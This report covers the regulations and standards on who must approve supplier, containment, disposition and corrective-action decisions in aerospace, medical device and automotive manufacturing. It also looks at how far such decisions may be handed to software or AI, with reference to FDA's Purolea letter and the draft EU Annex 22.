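# Human approval of supplier, containment and corrective-action decisions in aerospace, medical device and automotive manufacturing

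## The path of a defective part through a quality system

A quality management system (QMS) is the set of procedures, roles and records a manufacturer uses to make sure its products meet requirements. It governs how the company picks suppliers, inspects what they deliver, keeps its gauges accurate, files its records and handles defective parts. Manufacturers of aircraft, medical devices and cars have similar systems because the main standard in each industry is based on the same general standard, ISO 9001.

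Most work in a quality system needs nobody's permission, but at some points, called checkpoints here, it stops until an authorized person decides what happens next. Until then, a box of parts may sit in a locked cage or a record may stay open. Four of these decisions recur in all three industries: whether the company may use a supplier, whether it has found and held every suspect part, whether it may use a faulty part, and whether somebody has found and removed the cause of the fault. Software already does much of the preparation for these decisions. Whether it may also make them depends on the text that applies, since some texts specify a person and others require only a defined process.

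### Why regulators inspect the system as well as the product

An inspector who measures 50 housings knows the size of those 50 bores and has to infer the rest. Inspectors can't test every unit for some properties, such as the sterility of a sealed pack, because the test ruins the unit. So regulators also look at how the factory works.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed manufacturers' quality systems for decades. Under the older wording in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Location of manufacturing facilities* (2010) and the sections around it, a company that wanted a production certificate had to show that it could maintain a quality control system good enough for each article to meet its design. The FAA inspected the organization and its facilities before granting the certificate. Inspection and testing are still only one part of a quality system. The FAA's *AC 21-43A*,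 a guidance document for production approvals, covers them under one of many headings, which also include measuring equipment, nonconforming articles, corrective action, storage and records.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated device makers' production methods since 1978. Its current rule, the *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applies to the methods, facilities and controls behind a device. If a maker fails to comply with an applicable requirement, the device is legally "adulterated" under section 820.10(e) and can be seized, even if it works perfectly.

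### Four sources of obligation

The US law on civil aircraft production is in Part 21 of Title 14 of the federal code, which binds manufacturers whether or not they have agreed to it. A company that the FAA has authorized to produce aircraft, engines, propellers or parts is a production approval holder, and section 21.137 lists the procedures its quality system must contain. Some cover nonconformities, which are failures of a part, process or record to meet a stated requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires procedures for identifying, documenting, evaluating and segregating nonconforming articles and for deciding what to do with them, and only authorized individuals may make that final decision. A company that breaks the rules risks civil penalties and, at worst, suspension or loss of its approval. The European Union has its own Part 21, under which the European Union Aviation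 Safety Agency (EASA) or a national authority approves production organizations and can limit, suspend or revoke the approval.

In the US, the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), in force since February 2, 2026, governs quality systems for medical devices. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the rule incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016 and the definitions in clause 3 of ISO 9000:2015. Where the standard conflicts with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or its regulations, the Act and regulations take precedence. FDA also added provisions to keep the incorporated text consistent with its other requirements, according to its *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). FDA investigators inspect the factories. In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation also requires a quality management system, but for a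 device such as an infusion pump the auditor is a notified body, a private organization designated by a government. The maker cannot put the pump on the EU market without the notified body's certificate.

Car manufacturing differs from the other two industries in that no US federal law prescribes a quality system for makers of car parts. US vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and must recall vehicles with safety defects. European authorities check a manufacturer's production controls as part of type approval. Much of what a coolant-pump supplier must do therefore comes from standards and contracts.

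Quality standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. ISO 9001 is the general standard, and ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* reports that more than a million organizations in 189 countries use it. AS9100 adds requirements for aviation, space and defense, and IATF 16949 adds requirements for cars. ISO 13485 is for medical device makers. Certification bodies, rather than the bodies that write the standards, audit factories for a fee. Accreditation bodies oversee the certification bodies.

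A certified company that fails an audit requirement has a limited time to correct the problem. In aerospace the limit was 60 days in late 2025, and revised audit rules were planned to extend it to 90, according to *Update on the 9104 Series, 9101, and 9100 Transition* (Wagner, 2025), a presentation from the certification body PJR. If the company misses the deadline, the certification body must suspend its certificate. Under the revised rules, the company then has 15 days to tell its aerospace customers, which is probably the most damaging consequence. Those rules also require suspension after a substantiated ethics complaint. Wagner's example is a company that knowingly shipped nonconforming product without a proper decision on it.

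Customer contracts go into more detail. Wencor's *PMA Supplier Quality Requirements* (2025), now at revision P, is a typical 13-page specification from a seller of replacement aircraft parts. It refers to another standard, AS9102, to tell suppliers when to carry out a first article inspection, which is a full check of an early production part against its drawing. Car makers publish customer-specific requirements, which add to IATF 16949 for their own suppliers. The customer enforces these requirements and can reject a shipment, charge the supplier for sorting it, withhold new business or go elsewhere. For a small supplier, that threat can be more immediate than any regulator.

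In aviation, a company's own procedures have legal force, even though the company wrote them and can rewrite them. Section 21.146 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the holder of a production certificate to maintain its quality system in line with what the FAA approved. Section 21.137(l) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires internal audits to check compliance with that approved system, and the results must go to the manager responsible for corrective and preventive action. If the approved manual reserves a decision for a quality engineer, a clerk who makes it puts the company in breach of federal law, even where the regulation never mentions quality engineers. Device makers are in much the same position, because the QMSR requires them to follow the system they establish.

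### Where the standards stand

Three of the four standards are changing at once, which affects anyone who looks up a clause. ISO (2026) launched ISO 9001:2026 on September 16, 2026, to replace the 2015 edition. Brunato (2026), in *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*, calls the new edition "an evolution, not a revolution", with more on quality culture, ethical behavior and the management of change. Companies have three years to switch to it. From March 31, 2028, Global ACI (2026), the international accreditation organization, allows new certificates only to the 2026 edition, and certificates to the 2015 edition lapse after September 30, 2029, according to DNV's *ISO 9001 revision*.

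The aerospace industry uses AS9100 Revision D, dated September 20, 2016. The International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), which owns the content, still listed it as current in its February 2026 register, and Halldale's *AS9100 Certification Opens Global Aerospace Supply Chain* (2026) describes HAVELSAN, a Turkish defense company, as earning certification to it. Its successor will be called IA9100, replacing the separate American, European and Asian names. The release date has slipped repeatedly. Work began in 2021 with release expected in 2024, according to NASA's *Status of the Development of IA9100 Quality Management Systems Requirements* (2024). The IAQG then divided the work into a limited revision based on ISO 9001:2015 and a full revision to follow the new ISO 9001. Amtivo's *Aerospace Standard Revision* (2025), a certification body's running log, shows the target for the limited revision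 moving from 2025 to March 2026. Wagner counted about eight changes in the limited revision, all concerning supplier control, and expected the full revision in 2027.

The latest estimate is from August, when Lube (2026), in *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change*, expected IA9100 in late 2026 or early 2027. Lube links that date to the ISO 9001 revision, which suggests it refers to the full version, but does not separate the two stages. After so many missed dates, Revision D is the text to work from until IA9100 is on sale.

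The car industry's timetable is simpler. The International Automotive Task Force, the group of car makers and trade associations behind IATF 16949, plans a second edition for mid-2027. In its July communiqué, IATF (2026) calls the dates indicative and says the transition will end at the same time as the ISO 9001 transition. Two of its five priorities are relevant to the decisions in this report: firmer management of suppliers further down the chain, and customer-specific requirements, which users of the standard consistently name as a significant challenge. The task force hopes to move the requirements that car makers share into the standard.

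The QMSR, which applies to American device makers, names specific editions of two standards, ISO 13485:2016 and ISO 9000:2015. A new edition of ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard, came out in May 2026, but its definitions do not become part of US device law unless the FDA amends the rule.

### Three undersized bores

In an invented example, a supplier machines 4,000 metal pump housings and ships them to a pump maker in ten lots of 400. Each housing has a bore, a round hole in which a moving part of the pump turns, and the drawing specifies its minimum and maximum diameter. At incoming inspection, the check on goods as they arrive, an inspector measures 50 housings from lot 7 and finds three with bores that are too small.

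The housing could go into an aircraft fuel pump, an infusion pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, or a car's coolant pump. A tight bore could make any of these pumps bind. The obligations differ in each case, even though the measurements are the same.

Detecting a defective part takes little judgment. A computer connected to a gauge can check, for example, whether a diameter is within its limits. The inspector opens a nonconformity report, which records the failure to meet requirements, and the lot goes on hold.

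Besides the three bad housings, lot 7 contains 350 that nobody has measured. The remaining nine lots came from the same supplier, perhaps off the same machine. Some of these housings may be in the stockroom, some on the assembly line and some inside finished pumps. Containment means finding, separating and holding all parts that may share the defect, before anyone knows its cause. Software can trace lot numbers and block stock in seconds, but somebody has to decide which lots to include (lot 7 alone, its neighbors, or all ten) and then accept that the search has found every part in them. This is the first checkpoint at which a person typically decides. If pumps with undersized bores have already left the factory, the company has a quality escape, a nonconforming product outside its quality system. It may then have to tell customers or a regulator.

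Once the parts are in a cage, the company must decide what to do with them, a decision called the disposition. It can scrap the housings or return them to the supplier. It can rework them to meet the drawing, which is possible here because the bores are undersized and the excess metal can be removed. It can repair them, which makes them fit for use although they still depart from the original requirement. Or it can use them as they are. Using or releasing a part that does not meet its requirements takes a formal permission called a concession, and sometimes the customer or a regulator must also agree.

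In aerospace, a material review board often decides the disposition. Its members are authorized people, usually from engineering and quality. In 1971, FAA's *AC 21-1A* already described materials review as normally "of prime importance" in a quality control system. It said that reworked articles should be stamped once accepted, and that rejected ones should be plainly marked so that nobody could install them. Disposition is the second human checkpoint, and the one where a wrong decision most directly puts a bad part into a pump.

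Suppose the board orders rework and the supplier bores the three housings out to size. That is a correction, which removes a detected nonconformity. It does nothing about lot 11. A corrective action removes the cause so that the nonconformity does not recur. If the cause was a worn boring tool that nobody had replaced in time, a corrective action might be to limit the number of bores each tool may cut and have the machine stop at that limit. People in factories constantly confuse the two terms, but a company that records the rework as its corrective action has fixed three housings and left the process unchanged. Section 21.137(i) of the federal aviation rules requires action on the causes of both actual and potential nonconformities; the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) is unchanged from the 2013 edition. Action on the causes of potential nonconformities is called preventive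 action, because it is taken before anything has gone wrong.

To find the cause, the pump maker would normally turn to the supplier. In the car industry the answer comes back as an 8D report, a problem-solving record in eight disciplines:

1. Form a team that knows the part and the process.
2. Describe the problem: which housings, which dimension, how far out, since when.
3. Contain it, at the supplier as well as at the customer.
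4. Find the root cause, and find out why the supplier's own inspection let the housings through.
5. Choose corrective actions and test whether they would work.
6. Put them into effect and check the results.
7. Prevent recurrence, for instance by applying the new tool limit to similar machines and rewriting the procedures.
8. Close the report and credit the team.

Aerospace has a counterpart, ARP9136, which the IAQG register (2026) lists as the "9S Methodology". Medical device makers generally use the term CAPA, short for corrective and preventive action.

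An AI agent, a system that carries out several steps with little prompting, could search old reports for similar faults and draft all eight parts. The report still goes to someone at the pump maker, often a supplier quality engineer, for the third checkpoint, which is to judge whether a worn tool explains the three small bores in lot 7 and whether the new limit would have prevented them.

Closure comes later than suppliers would like. Wagner, writing about audit findings, puts the correction first, then the root cause, then the corrective action that brings the process back into line, and then any further steps to prevent recurrence. After that, somebody verifies that the action has worked and closes the record. For the housings, this means waiting for new lots and measuring them, because until then the only evidence is a plausible explanation and a changed machine setting. The person who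 signs the closure has to decide how many good bores are enough to show that the action worked.

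## Which rules name a human decision-maker, and which do not

None of the main regulations or standards specifies who must sign the closure of a corrective action. ISO 13485 requires a device maker to have a procedure for corrective action but lets the company decide who signs. Federal law does reserve the disposition of the three bad housings for authorized individuals, at least in an American aircraft factory. The signature on the closure is required by a company procedure or a customer contract, although people in quality departments often treat it as a legal requirement too.

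### How to read a clause

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Notes are only guidance. FDA kept its own definition of "manufacturer" in the QMSR partly because the ISO definition leaves much of the detail to notes.

The subject of most clauses is "the organization", meaning the company. FDA proposed to state explicitly that the word also covers a manufacturer as US device law defines one. A sentence that begins "the organization shall" puts a duty on the company without specifying which employee carries it out, or whether an employee does. Some clauses name no actor at all. Under clause 8.3.2 of ISO 13485, a company may accept a nonconforming product by concession only if "approval is obtained", and only the next sentence requires the company to record the identity of the person authorizing the concession.

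The wording falls into four grades, from the most to the least specific about who decides:

- (a) Only authorized individuals may decide. The clearest example is section 21.137(h) of the US aviation rules, on the disposition of nonconforming articles.
- (b) Somebody must approve the item, or the company must record who authorized it. Clause 8.2.6 of ISO 13485, for instance, requires a record of the person who authorized the release of a product.
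- (c) The company must define responsibility and authority for the decision. AS9100 does this for the approval status of suppliers.
- (d) The company must have a procedure or a documented process, and the text names no decision-maker. ISO 13485 treats corrective action this way.

Some clauses fall between grades. Clause 8.6 of ISO 9001 requires a company to keep evidence of "the person(s) authorizing the release" of a product, while clause 8.7 requires the record of a nonconformity to identify "the authority deciding the action". A person must be human, but an authority could be a job title or a board, and a lawyer might argue, with some strain, that it could be a computer system. Neither clause explains why the wording differs.

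The table grades six decisions. The last, product release, is permission to send a finished product to the customer. Companies use IATF 16949 together with ISO 9001, so the automotive column includes clauses from both.

| Decision | Aerospace | Medical devices | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier approval | AS9100D 8.4.1.1: define responsibility and authority for approval status (c). 14 CFR 21.137(c): supplier control procedures (d) | ISO 13485 7.4.1: criteria for evaluating and selecting suppliers (d) | IATF 16949 8.4.1.2: documented selection process (d) |
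| Containment | AS9100D 8.7.1: process must provide for containment (d). 14 CFR 21.137(h): procedures for segregation (d) | ISO 13485 8.3.1: define responsibilities and authorities for segregation (c) | IATF 16949 5.3.2: staff with authority to stop production and shipment (c) |
| Disposition | 14 CFR 21.137(h): authorized individuals only (a). AS9100D 8.7.1: process for approving the persons who decide (a) | ISO 13485 8.3.1: define responsibilities and authorities (c). For a concession, 8.3.2: approval, with the person's identity recorded (b) | ISO 9001 8.7.2: record the deciding authority (b). For use as is, IATF 16949 8.7.1.1: customer authorization (b) |
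| Root-cause acceptance | 14 CFR 21.137(i) and AS9100D 10.2.1: procedure or process (d) | ISO 13485 8.5.2: procedure (d) | IATF 16949 10.2.3: documented problem-solving process (d) |
| Corrective-action closure | AS9100D 10.2.1: review effectiveness (d) | ISO 13485 8.5.2: review effectiveness (d) | IATF 16949 10.2.3: verify effectiveness (d) |
| Product release | 14 CFR 21.137(o): individuals authorized to issue release documents, if the company issues them (a). AS9100D 8.6: evidence of who authorized release (b) | ISO 13485 8.2.6: record the person who authorized release (b) | ISO 9001 8.6: evidence of who authorized release (b) |

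The rules are most specific about disposition and release, the two decisions that let a physical part through. In all three industries, they are least specific about root causes and closure. A plausible reason is that a wrong root cause does its damage through later parts, which still have to pass inspection. But judging a root cause is also the most open-ended work in the table, and the rules do least to ensure that a person does it.

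Two of the lower grades understate how much the drafters had people in mind. IATF 16949 requires "multidisciplinary decision making" in choosing a supplier, which names nobody but is hard to reconcile with a single program ranking bids. Its containment clause concerns personnel who can stop a shipment and must be told promptly about nonconforming product. However, none of the containment clauses distinguishes between placing a hold and lifting one, although lifting a hold by mistake can injure someone, whereas placing one by mistake costs money.

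In aerospace, the federal rule on release applies only if the company chooses to issue authorized release documents, which certify that an engine, propeller or part conforms to its design. The company's procedures must then cover how it selects, appoints, trains, manages and removes the people who issue them. The European Part 21 has a similar role, "certifying staff", whom the production organization authorizes to sign.

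A grade is a minimum, and companies can set stricter requirements. A car maker can require a named engineer at the supplier to sign every 8D report, and an aircraft company can use its own approved manual to raise a decision from grade (d) to grade (a).

### The signature that FDA proposed and dropped

Medical devices have the most instructive history, because FDA changed its mind in public about how much human approval the records must show.

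The old Part 820, which the QMSR replaced, required signatures at particular points. In *Record signature requirements in proposed FDA 21 CFR 820 QMS Regulation*, a thread on a forum for quality professionals, Lazzara listed seven: design inputs, design outputs, document control, process validation, acceptance of incoming and finished products, label inspection, and the disposition of nonconforming product. According to Lazzara, ISO 13485 does not contain the word "signature". Adopting it unamended would have removed an explicit requirement that had applied to American device makers for decades.

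In February 2022 FDA proposed to restore signature requirements and apply them to more records. A manufacturer would have had to "obtain the signature for each individual who approved or re-approved the record", with the date. FDA attached the requirement to clause 4.2.5 of ISO 13485, which covers records across the quality system. It said that it needed this information to ensure that records were valid, and that it would accept electronic signatures because it cared more about substance than about "the physicality of the record".

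Many of the companies that Lazzara advised had no dedicated quality software. Their staff filled in a Word form, typed a name and date in the "Completed By" box, and saved the file. Lazzara objected that each of these forms would need a signature if every record did. Another forum member couldn't see how a manufacturer would prove who had created or changed a record without a signature. A third had always assumed that most records needed some kind of signature, and was surprised that typed names had been accepted. Lazzara replied that companies had used them for many years with no objection from FDA or the certification and notified bodies.

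The proposed phrase "each individual who approved" was ambiguous. It could have covered only records that require approval, or it could have implied that every record requires approval. Many companies read it the second way in their comments. FDA (2024) agreed that the proposal appeared to go further than either the old rule or ISO 13485, and removed the phrase from the final rule.

In the same response, to Comment 53 in the preamble, FDA restored part of the requirement. It wrote that the term "approved" in ISO 13485 means that the document, or a record of a type that the standard requires someone to approve, "has a signature and date". A preamble explains a regulation and is not part of it, so a company could in principle argue for another reading, though it would be making that argument to the agency that inspects it.

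The exact wording of each ISO clause therefore matters. A concession needs "approval", so whoever lets a device maker use an undersized housing as it is must sign and date the record. Procedures need approval before issue, so they need signatures too. The release clause doesn't mention approval but requires the company to record the identity of the person authorizing release. Read literally, that means a name but no signature, although the old rule required a signature. The corrective-action clause mentions neither an approval nor a person, so on the same reading closing an investigation requires neither a signature nor a name. Few companies will drop their release signatures because of this literal reading, and an investigator would probably ask why if they did.

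The move to ISO 13485 also removed the old regulation's requirement that each design review include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. FDA confirmed this after commenters noticed the change. Under the ISO clause, reviews include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist personnel, and manufacturers may choose whom to include.

### The Purolea letter

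None of those provisions mentions AI. FDA addressed it in an April 2 warning letter to a drug maker, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, and had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. Investigators pointed out that it had distributed drugs without first validating its process, which means showing that the process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent's output never included it.

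FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug maker's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. FDA said a company may use AI to help write such documents but violates the rule if it fails to review them. The letter went further by requiring "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for its manufacturing compliance.

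Section 211.22 of the drug regulations doesn't use the word "human". The regulations define the quality control unit as a person or "organizational element" that the firm designates, which on its face is closer to an assignment of authority than to a rule about individuals. FDA still interpreted this wording as requiring a human, which is useful evidence of how the agency would read similar wording elsewhere.

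How far this applies to devices is less certain. The statutory basis is nearly the same, since neighboring provisions of the same section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act require both drugs and devices to comply with good manufacturing practice. FDA also considers the two sets of rules similar enough that a company making a combined product, such as a drug in a delivery device, can follow one set plus specified parts of the other. However, section 211.22 does not apply to a maker of infusion pumps, and ISO 13485 does not provide for a quality control unit. The letter also came from FDA's drug center, and a warning letter gives the agency's view of one company's violations without setting a rule for others.

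For procedures and specifications, the difference hardly matters. ISO 13485 requires a company to review and approve documents before issue, and FDA takes "approve" to mean signed and dated, so a device maker that issued unread AI-written procedures would face the same problem as Purolea. No equivalent text covers the acceptance of a root cause. Purolea was also an easy case, because investigators found insects and filth in the building and the company had released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing the batch records. We can infer little from the letter about how FDA would treat a competent manufacturer that had tested its software carefully and let it close minor records on its own.

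In its response to Comment 60 in the QMSR preamble, FDA accepts automatic readers for checking device labels if a designated individual then examines at least a representative sample of the labels checked. FDA justified this fairly modest requirement by citing recalls of devices whose label errors the readers had missed. Often the reader's program contains only the basic label and ignores details that change from lot to lot, such as the control number and expiration date.

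### Europe's draft rule for medicines

European regulators have gone into more detail than FDA, again for medicines. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), covers AI in the manufacture of medicines and would supplement the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, an association of inspectorates, consulted on the text jointly with the European Commission. The annex would not bind a maker of pumps, but it addresses the same problem of a model's output feeding a quality decision, and no comparable draft exists for the three industries covered here.

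The draft covers "critical" applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it would permit only models that are both static, meaning they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the draft places generative AI and language models outside its scope and states that companies should not use them in critical applications.

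Under this wording, human approval does not make a critical use acceptable. When a company uses a language model for non-critical work, PIC/S provides for a "human-in-the-loop", a qualified person responsible for checking that the output is suitable. By contrast, FDA told Purolea that AI may help with specifications and production records, provided that an authorized person clears the result. A company that sells the same medicine in the United States and Europe could therefore find that a reviewed AI draft is acceptable to FDA but excluded in Europe if inspectors there regard the task as critical.

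For the models it does allow, the draft treats human review as a process that companies must test and monitor. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, clause 3.3 requires it to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 also requires the company to keep records, and may require a person to check every output. Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must first measure how well its people do the job.

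Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes an incident that shows why requiring approval alone may not be enough. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, advised a drug company whose AI tool graded deviations, or departures from procedure, by risk. Each grade looked reasonable and the quality team approved it, so an auditor checking only for signatures would have found none missing. A periodic review then revealed that the tool had graded every deviation at one site medium or low, including some that should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find terms from its training data, such as "sterile", it scored the event low.

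The consultation closed in October 2025 after about 1,300 comments. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications where companies had rigorously evaluated them and could justify the risk. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the industry already manages the high variability of its own employees, whom nobody expects to be deterministic, by training them, monitoring them and assigning responsibility.

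That is a fair reply to the draft's emphasis on identical outputs, but it doesn't answer the other difficulties Drapeau describes. If somebody else trained a model on much of the internet, a manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. It also cannot freeze a model that a vendor hosts and updates. A company can manage a variable employee partly because it knows when it has replaced that employee, but it may not know when a vendor has changed a hosted model. The confidence scores that the draft relies on to flag doubtful cases are unreliable for a language model, because it can assign a high probability to a false sentence.

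The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reconsidering the exclusion during 2026. In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), EMA's Brendan Cuddy said the drafting group had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model to the model's impact on the product. The agency then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1. According to the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the organizers asked experts what human oversight a company still needs once it has guardrails, meaning technical limits on a model's behavior. They also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough.

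In February 2026, EMA expected a final document by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' working group plans to send the final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to Pharmaceutical Online, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft as of November 4, so the exclusion of language models is only a proposal and may not appear in the final text.

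### The EU AI Act and the aviation authorities

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Ordinary quality-system software will usually fall outside that category, so the article will usually not provide a basis for requiring human approval.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs assessment by an outside body. An infusion pump that used AI to adjust the dose could qualify, but a program in the pump factory that recommends reworking three housings is not a component of the pump. As adopted, the Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars and aircraft to those industries' own legislation, so Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in those products.

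An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. The list includes the monitoring of workers, but not supplier approval, disposition or corrective action. Software that scored inspectors by the defects they missed, to help managers evaluate them, could well be high-risk. So could an AI system that tracked how consistently reviewers approve other AI outputs, if the company used it to judge the reviewers' performance, even though draft Annex 22 calls for similar monitoring.

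According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the Act's high-risk requirements are currently due to take effect on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Where Article 14 applies, it requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, but it does not require a person to make each decision. Article 17 can also mislead a quality manager who searches the Act for "quality management system", because the system it requires covers how companies that supply high-risk AI control their own development work.

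The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance covers AI in aircraft and their operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also covers production and maintenance, but its worked examples in those areas, planning corrosion inspections and finding damage in images, both help an inspector detect a problem. Neither document changes who may decide on a nonconforming part, so the American and European versions of Part 21 apply as written.

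### Whether a company may assign a decision to software

Software cannot be the decision-maker where a rule requires authorized individuals or the identity of a person. The dispute is about the lower two grades of rule, where the company defines the authority or only has to write a procedure.

Suppose a device maker's procedure has software suspend any housing supplier whose reject rate exceeds 2% in a quarter and reinstate it after three clean lots. ISO 13485 requires criteria for evaluating and selecting suppliers, and records of the results. The procedure has criteria and the software keeps the records, so it is hard to identify a clause that the company has broken. The standard also provides for the use of software in quality work. Clause 4.1.6 requires companies to validate software used in the quality system before they first use it. On this reading, the drafters deliberately left the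 choice of decision-maker to the company, since they wrote "person" elsewhere when they wanted to require one.

Other clauses in the same standards set conditions for people who do the work, but do not require that people do it. ISO 9001 requires top management to ensure that people understand their responsibilities and authorities, and ISO 13485 requires personnel whose work affects product quality to be competent through education, training, skills and experience. The opposing argument, that the standards require a human decision-maker, relies on these clauses because a program has no education. But a company that replaces a manual calculation with a validated spreadsheet hasn't broken the competence clause. ISO 9000, whose definitions are now part of US device law, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, with no mention of a person.

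FDA's rules require an electronic signature to come from an individual, so a program cannot sign for itself. A person must therefore approve anything that ISO 13485 requires a device maker to approve. This does not apply to clauses that require no approval, and FDA's reading of "approved" does not extend to AS9100 or IATF 16949.

On accountability, Drapeau argues that people and models can share work but cannot share a signature, and that no supplier agreement relieves a quality unit of responsibility for what it approved. This is right, and those who sign can face serious personal consequences, but it doesn't follow that a person must make every decision. A plant manager is accountable for the torque that an automatic screwdriver applies to thousands of screws, even though the manager doesn't approve each one. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the arrangement, and a company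 can meet that requirement by having a person authorize the software and review its results.

The permissive reading is better for clauses that ask only for a procedure, and probably for most that ask the company to define authority. It is much safer for fixed rules than for AI models. A quality engineer who approves the rule "send undersized bores to rework and scrap oversized ones" knows what will happen to any housing, and has in effect made those decisions in advance. An engineer who approves a language model to judge root causes can't know what it will conclude about a given lot. Validation can estimate how often the model will be wrong, but only for cases like those in the test, which are unlikely to include the unusual causes that most need investigating.

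A company that wants to use the freedom these clauses give must first document the change. In a device company, someone must sign and date the procedure that hands the decision over. In an American aircraft factory, the change is also subject to FAA review, and section 21.150 requires the company to notify the agency immediately in writing if the change may affect inspection, conformity or airworthiness.

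## Approving a supplier and its parts

Long before lot 7 arrived, someone at the pump maker approved the company that machined the housings, and probably the housing itself. No American regulator does this for the buyer. The FAA does not approve suppliers, and manufacturers cannot rely on FAA surveillance to control their suppliers, according to the agency's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (AC 21-43A, 2015). The FDA's device regulation doesn't apply to companies that only make components.

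Section 21.137(c) of the aviation rules requires procedures to ensure that what a supplier provides meets the manufacturer's requirements. It also requires a process for suppliers to report nonconforming items they have already released. Until 2016, the test was whether the part matched the approved design. FAA's *Changes to Production Certificates and Approvals* (2015) uses sheet-metal parts to explain the change. A manufacturer may order rivet holes smaller than their final size because it will finish them during assembly. A supplier that drills them to the final size then delivers a nonconforming part, even though the part matches the approved design. By the same reasoning, an undersized bore could be correct if the pump maker had ordered it that way.

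### The evidence

A buyer needs more evidence for a part that could do more harm if it were defective. Clause 7.4.1 of ISO 13485 requires a device maker's criteria for choosing suppliers to cover the supplier's ability and performance and the effect of the purchased product on the device, in proportion to the device's risk. The housing of an infusion pump needs more scrutiny than the carton it ships in. Clause 8.4.1.2 of IATF 16949 adds the risk of an interruption in supply, so a careful supplier with one old furnace and no backup could still be a high risk to a car maker.

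In aviation, a manufacturer should evaluate a supplier before the supplier provides any parts. The FAA strongly encourages a visit, depending on the part's category and complexity, the number of subcontractors involved, and whether the manufacturer can inspect the part on arrival. An inspector can measure a bore at the receiving dock, but heat treatment is harder to check because some of its effects are visible only after someone cuts the part open. For this reason, buyers separately approve heat treatment, welding and plating, which the industry calls special processes.

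A certificate is the easiest evidence to collect. It covers a particular site and scope of work, but doesn't show that the supplier can hold the tolerance on this bore. *AS9100 Rev D* allows a buyer to use certificates and other customers' approvals in its evaluation, but a note in the standard describes this data as only one element of supplier control. The buyer's own audit can reveal more. An auditor who watched the boring machine for an hour might have noticed that nobody had a rule for replacing the tool.

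The FAA recommends a first article inspection for a new supplier, a new production line, or a change in the manufacturing process. The buyer also needs a capability study to find out whether the supplier can keep making good parts. This study compares the natural variation of the process with the tolerance.

The usual index, Ppk, is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer drawing limit, divided by three standard deviations. If the drawing allows a bore between 12.000 and 12.020 mm, and the bores average 12.009 mm with a standard deviation of 0.0015 mm, Ppk is 0.009 / 0.0045, or 2.0. Huf's *Ford Motor Company Customer-Specific Requirements* (2025), a car-lock maker's digest of Ford's rules for its own suppliers, requires a Ppk above 1.67, calculated from at least 125 measurements of a stable process.

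That result describes the process only at the time of the study, so the approval could have been correct when somebody signed it. If the tool later wears until the average bore is 12.0023 mm, with the same spread, Ppk falls to about 0.5. If the bore sizes are normally distributed, roughly 6% will be too small, which matches the three in 50 that the inspector found in lot 7.

The gauge matters too, because its error takes up part of the tolerance. SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) accepts a gauge if measurement error takes up less than 10% of the tolerance and rejects it above 30%. Between those limits, the supplier must ask an SMP quality engineer. Software can calculate the percentage and settle the cases outside that range, leaving the rest to the engineer.

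Delivery and defect history is the most persuasive evidence for an existing supplier but is missing for a new one. That history also depends on how thoroughly the buyer inspects the parts. A pump maker that measures 50 housings in each lot of 400 will record fewer defects than one that measures all 400, so its supplier will look better.

### Status and scope

The company records the outcome in a register. Clause 8.4.1.1 of *AS9100 Rev D* requires the register to give each supplier's status, such as approved, conditional or disapproved, and the scope of the approval, such as a product type or process family. The company must also assign authority to decide and change the status, and define the conditions for using a supplier that is not fully approved. ISO 13485 does not prescribe these status categories. In practice, the multidisciplinary decision-making in IATF 16949 usually means that purchasing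 cannot choose the cheapest bidder without involving quality and engineering.

The scope of a supplier's approval is easy to overlook. A supplier approved only for machining is not approved for heat treatment, even though its name is on the approved list. Under FAA guidance, purchase orders should go only to suppliers on a controlled list that records their scope. Purchasing software can enforce this well by blocking heat treatment orders to a machining supplier, however urgently the production manager wants the parts.

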